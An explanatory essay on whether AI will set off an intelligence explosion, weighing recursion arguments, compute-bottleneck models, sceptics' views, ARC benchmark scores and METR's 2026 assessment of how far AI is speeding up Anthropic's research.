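Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional and works at OpenAI but speaks for himself, distinguishes weak from strong recursion by who directs the work. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron to make iron, railways carried the materials for more railways, and programmers use software to write software. In strong recursion, a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor by itself. Ball thinks this has never happened. Even people don't qualify, since each generation passes on more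 knowledge but doesn't design better brains for its children.

Ball considers METR's assessment good evidence of weak recursion but sees almost no evidence of the strong kind. METR measured the speed-up on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people usually specify those tasks, following goals set by managers. He adds that METR ruled out only training compute as the cause. AI companies have also greatly increased inference compute, which runs finished models, and those models now write code, design experiments and generate training data. So the acceleration still depends on how much computing power a company can afford.

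He thinks even weak recursion could make AI improve faster over the coming year than ever before, and make it more dangerous in fields such as biology and code-breaking. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in February 2026, he expected each leading company's effective workforce to grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, with AI agents making up nearly all of it. He thought this might only bring faster progress of a familiar kind, but might also change AI fundamentally.

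Ball's policy conclusions follow from this distinction. He wants laws and norms that keep people in real control of AI development, and he would require the largest companies to admit outside evaluators, report worrying incidents and undergo audits. But he opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, because it would also block medical advances and the AI tools companies use to make their models safer. OpenAI would have a lot to lose from such a ban, so his opposition is best judged on the reasons he gives.

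People who expect an explosion can reply that weak recursion may become strong recursion. The smith still made every decision when he worked with iron, whereas AI is taking over a growing share of the researcher's decisions. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes Altman's description of the present stage as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". An explosion also doesn't strictly require strong recursion. If people still chose every goal but AI kept shortening the work that followed, each improvement could come sooner than the last.

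Ball's distinction therefore matters more for human control than for speed. By his definition, an AI that planned and built its successor without people setting the tasks would prove strong recursion, but faster progress alone would not.

### The economists' version

Noah Smith summarises the work of the economists Luis Garicano, of the London School of Economics, and Alex Imas in Noahpinion. They find that AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress has cost more than the one before, and ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration, though Naam notes that their analysis doesn't settle how much AI itself contributed. Their view would look much weaker if AI progress kept accelerating after spending stopped accelerating.

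Computer chips are the classic example of research getting harder. To double the number of components on a chip, the industry needs over 18 times the research staff that the same step required in the early 1970s, according to work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, cited in The Korea Times. Chips still improved for decades because the industry kept hiring more researchers. People who expect an explosion can take this as encouraging, since a company that can copy its AI researchers could increase its workforce 18-fold far faster than the chip industry did.

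The benefit of extra researchers depends on how well labour can replace compute. Under Cotra's square-root formula, enough labour can always raise output further. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a less favourable formula. With labour *L* and compute *K* both set to 1 today, research output is (½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ). If ρ is negative, adding only one input raises output only up to a limit. The article uses a ρ of −0.4, from an estimate for American manufacturing. As *L* grows without limit and *K* stays at 1, the labour term shrinks to zero and output approaches (½)^(−2.5), or nearly six times today's level.

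| Research labour, with compute fixed | Output under Cotra's formula | Output when ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.4 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 3.9 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 4.9 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000 times | 5.6 times |

The two formulas give similar results for a tenfold increase in labour but very different results for a millionfold increase. Current evidence about modest uplifts therefore gives little indication of which formula would hold for a vast AI workforce.

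In July, METR (2026) discussed a smaller version of the same problem, asking how much more a researcher's work is worth if they produce eight times as much code. The answer depends on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of thinking and experiments. The note offers a guess that overall research and development would double in speed at a researcher uplift of about 3.5-fold.

AI researchers' experience supports the idea that compute is the limit. Most of the researchers questioned for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said the running time of experiments would hold back progress if AI could supply abundant research labour. One said their experiments already had to queue for compute.

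One good reply is that AI research may be more flexible than a factory, because a skilled researcher can learn the same thing from a smaller or better-chosen experiment. Another is that more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, so useful compute doesn't stay fixed. And even a sixfold limit would allow six years' worth of software progress in one year, at least until ideas became harder to find. That would be a single large speed-up of the kind this view predicts, but people could easily mistake its early stages for an explosion.

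In Mounk's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Garicano compares AI with the industrial revolution and expects its impact to accelerate. But he thinks weak links will hold back growth. Even if AI invented many cancer drugs, each would still need years of clinical trials. This is a better argument against a sudden economic explosion than against software feedback, since a company doesn't need a clinical trial to train its next model.

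### Growth through broad automation

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu think the focus on automated research is a mistake. They worked at Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. In Patel's *AGI is still 30 years away*, an interview recorded soon after AI 2027 appeared, they predicted that artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2045 or later. They rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion but still expected explosive economic growth.

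Besiroglu said that talking about an intelligence explosion was like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines became far more powerful, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities changed at the same time, and growth depended on all of them. He expects AI to follow the same pattern. Very capable systems would be one part of a wider change, so growth would come from automating work across the economy rather than from a data centre full of automated researchers alone.

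AI progress might depend on the rest of the economy for data. Transformer explains that AI can generate its own practice problems in mathematics and coding because software can check the answers. To learn messier kinds of work, AI needs more experience of the real world, which widespread use could supply. People who expect faster progress reply that an automated researcher would soon invent a way for AI to learn from as few examples as people need. If it did, AI could master new fields without waiting for the economy to change.

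The two sides are closer on economic growth than on research. *75x more capable than the best human human at AI research*, written by someone who expects an explosion, gives about 60% odds of extremely fast change, with the economy growing by well over 10% a year. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* allows for more than one kind of feedback loop. If broad automation led to more chips and robots, and these led to better AI, the growth that Erdil and Besiroglu expect could become an intelligence explosion by a slower route. Erdil and Besiroglu disagree most strongly with the AI Futures Project about whether AI research can advance rapidly while the rest of the economy stays much the same.

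### Does the difference matter?

Noah Smith thinks it is too early to tell whether there will be an explosion. He says that depends on whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. But he argues in Noahpinion that steady progress would have much the same result. He points out that nobody counts AI's rapid rise in mathematics as an explosion, and he expects AI at its present pace to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years.

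The economic effects might look sudden with or without an explosion. Businesses tend to adopt a technology once it becomes useful enough to pay for itself, so smooth technical progress can produce abrupt local changes. Smith cites research on electrification and computer-controlled machines, where productivity rose quickly after adoption and then levelled off.

Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, doesn't rely on an explosion for his warnings either. His case for superintelligence in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* requires only that new models continue to be more intelligent than earlier ones, as GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, until they surpass people.

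Smith also doubts that slowing AI down would help much if an explosion is possible. Halving the pace might delay the explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037, and he thinks AI safety research would fall behind once the explosion began. He says that if progress is steady, a slowdown might give safety research time to catch up.

This last point weakens Smith's claim that the dispute matters little. If slowing down works in one case and fails in the other, governments need to know which case they are in. Speed also affects how many models people can test, and how many mistakes they can correct, before AI surpasses humans. Smith's argument is stronger as a warning to people who find the case against an explosion reassuring. AI could transform the economy and become hard to control even if every critic is right about the feedback loop.

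## The case that present AI methods are not close

Naam and Garicano accept that AI is speeding up research but question how much this feedback can accelerate it. Other sceptics think that large language models (LLMs), the networks behind ChatGPT and Claude that learn by predicting text, lack something that general intelligence requires. Still others focus less on what the models can do than on the economy, which they think will need decades to reorganise around them.

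The claim that present methods are not close to producing very intelligent AI is separate from the claim that firms will adopt AI slowly. People often confuse the two because both suggest that nothing dramatic is about to happen. A company could build a superb AI that most firms took twenty years to use well, or firms could quickly adopt an AI that never became very intelligent. Evidence for one claim may therefore be irrelevant to the other.

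### LeCun and world models

Yann LeCun won the Turing Award in 2018 for his work on neural networks. He considers LLMs a dead end and left Meta to build an alternative at his start-up AMI Labs, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. He gave a recent version of his argument in Seoul on 12 October, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 covered in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). It runs roughly like this:

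1. Human-like intelligence requires the ability to predict what will happen in the physical world, including the results of one's own actions.
2. LLMs learn to predict the next word. This works well for code and mathematics, where sequences are fairly predictable, but most of the physical world is much harder to predict.
3. So the next breakthrough will come from "world models", systems that learn how the physical world behaves, and not from LLMs.

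LeCun's own design, JEPA, builds an internal representation of its surroundings and makes predictions within that representation instead of predicting every word. When he presented it in Paris in September, he said LLMs were not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026).

LeCun's favourite evidence is that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours, while no company has a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could. He thinks LLMs lack what the teenager gained from sixteen years of looking at the world. The Vietnamese site Kiến Thức reports his calculation in *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*. A typical LLM trains on about 20 trillion tokens of roughly three bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about two megabytes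 of visual data a second, which comes to around 100 terabytes.

The comparison shows that a small child has seen a great deal, but bytes are a poor measure of how much a person learns. Most of what a child sees in one second repeats what they saw the second before, and children born blind still grow up intelligent.

Even if LeCun is right about the physical world, his argument doesn't rule out software feedback. He accepts that LLMs are very good at code and mathematics, which make up much of AI research, and an automated researcher doesn't need physical skills such as driving. It might even invent the method he thinks is missing. His argument is stronger against industrial feedback, which needs robots that can cope with unfamiliar places and objects.

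### Marcus and Karpathy on reliability

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, thinks general intelligence means flexibility in unfamiliar, open-ended situations, whereas AI does best on tasks with answers that a computer can check. Benchmarks mostly consist of such tasks, so high scores don't show that a system is generally intelligent. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make this case in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply to an essay in *Nature*. Their argument is about the burden of proof, so it gives a reason to doubt that general intelligence has arrived, but not to think it is far away.

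Marcus has become somewhat more positive about the technology. In December 2025 he called LLMs a "dress rehearsal" for artificial general intelligence and argued that they would probably never deliver the revolution their developers had promised (Axios, *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, 2025). When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the following September, he said it looked like a genuine advance (Marcus, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). He was especially pleased that it wrote out symbolic models of the puzzles it was solving, an approach he had campaigned for for nearly a decade. But he said the key question was how robust this ability was, and he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

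This makes his criticism weaker evidence for a long delay. If companies are already adding what he said was missing, the remaining obstacle may be reliability, which engineers might improve gradually.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later ran Tesla's self-driving work, thinks gradual improvement will take a long time. In an interview with Patel, *AGI is still a decade away*, he said that AI agents could not yet do an employee's job because, among other weaknesses, they didn't keep learning from experience and were poor at using computers. He compared this with self-driving cars, where going from 90% reliability to 99% took about as much work as reaching 90%, and going from 99% to 99.9% took about as much again, as did each further "nine". A convincing demonstration can therefore come many years before a dependable product.

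The interview predates GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI claims sets a new standard in computer and browser use, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026). One of the weaknesses Karpathy listed has therefore probably shrunk. His estimate of a decade was also a judgement based on experience rather than a calculation. The comparison with driving is still useful, but it applies best to work where a single mistake can have serious consequences. In AI research, a failed experiment usually wastes only time and compute.

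Some of the best evidence on reliability comes from a Princeton team led by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. He described it in his July keynote to a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026). None of the agent benchmarks the team examined distinguished between an agent that always succeeds on 70% of tasks and one that fails unpredictably on any task 30% of the time. Both have 70% accuracy, but a business can use the first by giving it only the tasks it can do, while it can't safely leave the second unsupervised.

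The team therefore measured how consistently agents performed and how well they coped with small changes, recognised their own failures and avoided irreversible damage. Across about two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose sharply but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. All these models came out before Astra, so the result can't show whether the gap has since closed.

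### Chollet's essay against the explosion

François Chollet, a French AI researcher, argued directly against Good in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He had two main arguments.

One of Chollet's arguments was that intelligence is tied to its environment. A human brain works well because it evolved with a human body and grows up in a human culture. Most of what people can do depends on language, books, tools and other people, and someone with an exceptional brain but ordinary circumstances usually has an ordinary life. Chollet also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. He concluded that improving the brain alone, whether human or artificial, would soon run into limits set by its environment.

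The theorem only weakly supports this, because it counts every conceivable problem equally, and nearly all of them are patternless noise that nobody needs to solve. A machine could be better than people at every problem that matters without contradicting the theorem. The argument about environment is stronger, although an AI inside a leading company already has access to a large part of human knowledge, many tools and thousands of copies of itself.

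Chollet also argued that feedback alone does not cause an explosion, because science already improves itself without one. Discoveries produce better instruments and methods, which help scientists make more discoveries. Yet he argued that scientific progress has stayed roughly steady while the number of scientists has grown exponentially, because the easy discoveries run out, larger fields are harder to coordinate and newcomers have more to learn. He expected AI research to go the same way.

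Chollet's argument from history is similar to the economists' argument that ideas get harder to find, and is the better of the two. But it is hard to tell whether scientific progress has been steady, because there is no agreed way to measure the importance of a discovery. The number of human scientists also grew far more slowly than a company could copy AI systems that do research. The history therefore shows that feedback can fail to cause an explosion, but not what happens when the research workforce grows that quickly.

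In a more recent criticism, quoted by the journalist Derek Thompson, he says that AI still "cannot operate without supervision" and can't do any job that existed in 2022 from end to end, even translation or customer support. This claim is narrower than the one in his essay. It could be true today and false in two years, and supervised AI can still make research much faster.

### Scores on the ARC tests

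Chollet also created a series of tests to measure the adaptability he thought AI lacked. In ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few coloured grids, works out the rule that changes one into another and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games.

Scores on both tests rose very quickly. When the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs them, launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, the best reasoning models scored only a few per cent. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), as revised in April, gives the best score at that test's launch, and its later pages on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra give the other scores.

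| Date | Test | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Best reasoning models | Low single digits |
| February 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, as Google announced | 77.1% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, adapted set-up | 99.9% |

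Astra's two scores come from running the same model with different software around it. The standard set-up is the same for every company's models. The adapted set-up let Astra keep its internal state between moves and manage its working memory in its own way, as Diario TI explains in *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026). With that set-up, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than people on average, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

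Critics object that competitors can't use the adapted set-up. That makes 62.7% the fairer figure for comparing models, but 99.9% is more relevant to what a company can achieve with its own model, since a company automating its research would use the best software it had. On either figure, the best score rose from almost nothing to well over half in under six months.

Sceptics answer that the games are still closed, have definite goals and are deterministic, meaning that the same move always has the same effect. The foundation agrees, and says that a nearly perfect score is not proof of artificial general intelligence. This is a fair point about what the test measures, but anyone who cited low ARC scores as evidence that present methods couldn't handle unfamiliar problems can no longer do so. Astra's symbolic models are also evidence that a system built on an LLM can work out how a new environment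 behaves, at least when the environment is small and follows fixed rules.

Marcus's harder test is a bet he made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on whether AI would be able to do most of a list of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to making a Nobel-quality discovery. When Astra came out, Marcus knew of no AI that had done any of them, though Diario TI reports that three days later he thought Astra might manage one or two. An AI could fail most of these tasks and still be excellent at AI research, so the bet is a better test of general intelligence than of whether an intelligence explosion is near.

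### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor are the best-known defenders of the view that change will be slow even if AI becomes very capable. They set it out in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy. In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan argued as follows:

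1. AI affects the economy in four stages. Developers improve the models, companies turn them into products, people start using the products, and organisations then change how they work.
2. The last stage is the slowest and takes decades. It has barely begun, even in software engineering.
3. Many of the remaining obstacles are outside the laboratory, such as clinical trials that take 10 to 15 years.
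4. So no achievement inside an AI company will suddenly put everyone out of work.

His main historical example is the electric factory. Owners gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came about forty years later, after they had rearranged whole factories around machines that could be powered separately and changed how they hired and trained workers.

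Narayanan applies the same reasoning to programming. He divides the work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering and maintaining the result. Writing code was perhaps a third of the job. If AI made that third instantaneous and nothing else changed, programmers would finish their work only 1.5 times as fast.

He takes recursive self-improvement seriously but doesn't think it would automatically produce human-like AI or superintelligence. At one extreme, the term could mean that a model suggests many small changes and a program keeps the ones that work, which he calls "glorified hyperparameter search". At the other, it could require AI to replace the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers. He expects AI to improve most at things a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency, and much less at creativity, which nobody knows how to test well.

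This concedes a lot, since better efficiency is what software feedback produces. Narayanan also says that his framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and he gives recursive self-improvement as his example. But in a conversation published by O'Reilly, he said that it would not be an exception to the usual pattern of slow adoption. Both statements can be true if the discontinuity he has in mind is much larger than the self-improvement he expects soon, but then his forecast depends on that expectation.

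The factory example, like Garicano's point about clinical trials, is stronger evidence against a sudden transformation of the whole economy than against an intelligence explosion, because an AI company can change its own working methods without waiting for hospitals or law firms to change theirs.

### Adoption and output

Firms appear to be adopting AI quickly but gaining from it slowly. The share of American firms telling the Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (2026) in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*. McKinsey (2026) found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

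Everyday use is lower still. In a global PwC survey, only 14% of workers used generative AI daily and 6% used agents, Business Standard reports in *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed*. A company counted as an adopter may have only a few employees who rely on the technology.

The gap between activity and results also appears in programming, where AI is most advanced. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). This fits Narayanan's account of programming, but the bottleneck may not be permanent, because AI could also improve at deciding what to build and testing the result.

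Evidence about jobs is more mixed. Narayanan points out that radiologists' employment has grown despite Hinton's prediction that they would soon be unnecessary, and that translators' employment has stayed about level although AI nearly matched them almost a decade ago. However, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. So AI may already be affecting who gets hired, even though it hasn't caused mass unemployment. This evidence gives little support to the more confident prediction in the title of *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, a June 2026 essay that Narayanan and Kapoor list in *At a glance*.

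### Which claims have been overtaken

The claim that LLM-based systems can only repeat familiar patterns no longer holds, given the ARC scores and recent results in mathematics. In July, Narayanan said that LLMs seemed nowhere near making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries, and illustrated the point with a remark by Patel. By autumn, Patel was citing AI's solution of a Millennium Prize problem as a reason to expect rapid progress. In November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof was initially 17.4 million lines long, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

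If that proof holds up, it is very hard to maintain that AI can't contribute to major discoveries. It wouldn't undermine Narayanan's distinction between what a computer can check and what it can't, because a formal proof is about as checkable as any work can be. Naam makes the related point that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to be able to score them.

The claims about reliability, unsupervised work and the physical world are better supported. Agents still need people to catch their mistakes, and the self-driving car LeCun describes, one that can go anywhere, does not exist. The claim that economies reorganise slowly also holds up, and it has the best measurements behind it. But none of these sceptics has shown that AI must master all of this before it can take over most AI research, a much narrower job that AI companies are trying especially hard to automate.

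## How much AI speeds up AI research today

Outsiders can test a model once a company releases it, but they can rarely see how the company made it or how much AI helped. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the main exception. It contains the most direct evidence so far on how fast a leading company is improving its models and why.

### What METR could see

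From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff assessed whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether a bottleneck was likely to stop it. According to the summary of METR's access that thezvi quotes, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, past measurements of algorithmic efficiency, training compute figures, staff numbers, and records of code and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key Anthropic staff and met often with the two researchers there who knew most about measuring the acceleration. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

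In exchange, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic made extensive cuts, which it described as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on redacted material. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

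There are some reasons to trust that judgement. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies do give it free access to their models. The team also hadn't expected a large acceleration, given diminishing returns and the dependence of progress on compute, so its result is harder to attribute to bias.

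### Where the figure of 1.9 comes from

METR's main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index. Such an index has to compare models that took different tests, some much harder than others. Epoch AI does this with a model from educational testing that gives each test two parameters, a difficulty *D* and a sharpness *α*. A model with capability *C* should then score

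1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

on that test. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%, and a high *α* means that scores rise steeply around that point. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, because other models link the tests.

METR then found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user who redrew METR's chart puts the newer trend at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. According to METR, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, the past year brought as much benchmark progress as the two years from October 2023.

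The result depends partly on models that nobody outside Anthropic can use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which finished training between July and October and which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 when it released a smaller model, Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's estimate is higher because it includes the newer models.

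The confidence interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in the fit. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 is a judgement based partly on the redacted evidence. Most project staff thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

### Why the public trend looks steadier

Epoch's public index shows no such doubling in the rate of improvement over the past year. The best public score rose about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra thirteen months later, it rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year.

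This doesn't contradict METR, because METR studied one company, Anthropic, and included its unreleased models. If those models are as good as their scores suggest, the public trend should steepen when they or their successors come out. But Anthropic could also have sped up because it was catching up with its rivals, as Naam argues. After METR's assessment, the blogger nostalgebraist suggested a specific way this could have happened, in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread that began in 2024.

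In 2024, OpenAI began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering. The public frontier then started rising about twice as fast. nostalgebraist points out that this acceleration came from OpenAI, which pulled ahead of everyone else, and that Anthropic's models did not speed up that year. Anthropic's models sped up by about the same amount in late 2025, and the public index shows this too. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused the first acceleration, so the second might also have come from the change in training methods, which would have reached Anthropic a year later. Each company would then have doubled its pace once, which would explain why the frontier is not moving four times as fast as it did at the start of 2024.

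Epoch's own analysis from April 2026 fits the first half of this account. Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and linked the acceleration to reasoning models. To check the result, it prepared its data in four ways, for instance by counting only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases of three leading companies.

METR agrees that causes other than AI probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, but says AI is responsible for most of it now. METR and nostalgebraist therefore disagree mainly about why the faster pace has lasted. A new training method can keep scores rising faster for more than a year, as it seems to have done at OpenAI. METR had Anthropic's internal records of the gains from each kind of training. These should help separate the two explanations, but they aren't public. If progress at Anthropic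 sped up again without another new training method, that would be much better evidence that AI is the cause.

METR also lists reasons why Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. If nostalgebraist's account is right, one possible reason is that Anthropic spent much of that period without the gains OpenAI already had. If the company's normal rate was 20 points a year instead of 15, its current rate of 29 would be only 1.45 times as fast.

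Part of the rise could also have been a single jump. In early 2026, Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models above Opus, which had been its largest. A larger model can raise scores once without any change in the pace of research. METR argued that a jump doesn't explain the whole rise, and dprkay's charts support this. But dprkay found that a jump at Mythos, combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fit the scores quite well. This result comes from an informal replot of a few points, so it can't replace METR's estimate, but it shows that the public part of the evidence is compatible with a smaller acceleration.

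### Tasks that are easy to check

The AECI mostly measures tasks with checkable answers, so, like other benchmarks, it may exaggerate progress in messier work. METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration partly for this reason, and that it is less certain how far the result applies to broader and vaguer tasks.

However, METR also saw evidence that the AECI had sometimes understated growth in the models' practical impact. Some of the growth rates it examined had recently risen further, and a straight line fitted to a whole year would partly hide that rise. So the index could either overstate or understate growth. Two weeks after the assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on METR's own tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They too found rapid improvement in the skills that matter for AI research, and said these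 skills were getting harder to measure.

The best evidence on the other side is Naam's finding that the length of OpenAI's real research tasks has grown slowly. He used hardly any data from Anthropic because he thinks its published figures are less detailed than OpenAI's. His result therefore doesn't show that METR was wrong about Anthropic, but it does make it risky to assume that every leading company has sped up as much.

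### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR, which had the company's figures for several kinds of training, ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Compute had been growing steadily all along, but the earlier trend already reflected that growth.

METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, but this was a very uncertain guess, and its reasons are mostly redacted. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people and made few contributions entirely on its own, although there were signs that this would soon change.

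Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full, he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He defended the redactions, saying that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would make the risks worse.

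### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a fourfold labour uplift means that a company would be equally happy to keep its AI tools or to give them up and have its employees work four times as fast. The speedup would apply to all their work, including meetings and thinking as well as coding.

Cotra's estimate of a tenfold uplift is easier to test when written as two formulas. Let *s* be how many times faster AI makes overall progress, and let *k* be the growth rate of training compute divided by the normal growth rate of algorithmic progress. Algorithmic progress must then run *m* times as fast, where

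*m* = *s* + (*s* − 1)*k*.

If labour has a weight of *w* in the Cobb–Douglas formula and experimental compute stays on its old path, the labour uplift *L* is

*L* = *m*^(1/*w*).

Cotra weights labour and compute equally, so *w* is ½. The table starts from her case of a ninefold uplift and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Algorithmic progress, *m* | Labour uplift, *L* |
|---|---|---|
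| None (*s* = 2, *k* = 1, *w* = ½) | 3 times | 9 |
| Training compute grows half as fast as algorithms improve (*k* = ½) | 2.5 times | 6.3 |
| AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast | 2.4 times | 5.8 |
| AI makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast | 1.5 times | 2.2 |
| Labour matters more than experimental compute (*w* = 0.7) | 3 times | 4.8 |
| Experimental compute is 1.5 times its expected level | 3 times | 6 |
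| Labour substitutes poorly for compute (*ρ* = −0.4) | 3 times | 22 |

The pace of 1.7 comes from METR's central estimate, assuming AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration, and 1.24 comes from the same calculation at the low end of METR's range. Squaring magnifies any error in the pace, so the uplift rises from about two at a pace of 1.24 to about nine at a pace of 2. With dprkay's slope of 1.63 and the same 80% share, the uplift would be about four.

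The last row gives the highest uplift in the table, but if compute were as hard to replace as that row assumes, further labour would add little, making an intelligence explosion less likely.

Cotra finally raises the estimate from a range of four to nine to about ten, to allow for ideas getting harder to find. If AI has put research a year ahead, and a year's progress makes the next improvement 20% harder, researchers need 1.2 times the output to keep the same pace. With compute fixed, that takes 1.2², or 1.44, times the labour, which raises an uplift of 6.3 to about 9 and one of 9 to about 13. The 20% is only an illustration, and the real number could be much smaller or larger.

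The calculation also assumes, less obviously, that test scores rising twice as fast means effective compute is growing twice as fast. That would be wrong if Anthropic had found a way of training that raises scores on these tests without making its models better in general, or if scores had become easier to raise at the present level of capability. In either case, the researchers would have needed less help than Cotra calculates.

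### What people say about their own productivity

The twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported comes from informal polls on Slack in October. It is the average answer of employees who used the most capable internal model, and double the figure that staff gave a few months earlier for Mythos 5. METR called these answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

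Earlier, in April, Anthropic reported a fourfold gain from Mythos and said it took the figure seriously. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful as making every employee four times faster at everything. It said that if it believed this, it would radically shorten its AI timelines.

The classic warning against relying on self-reports is a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025 (Becker and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen programmers completed 246 tasks in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the results.

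| Who estimated, and when | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Economists, predicting | 39% shorter |
| Machine-learning experts, predicting | 38% shorter |
| The programmers, before starting | 24% shorter |
| The programmers, after finishing | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

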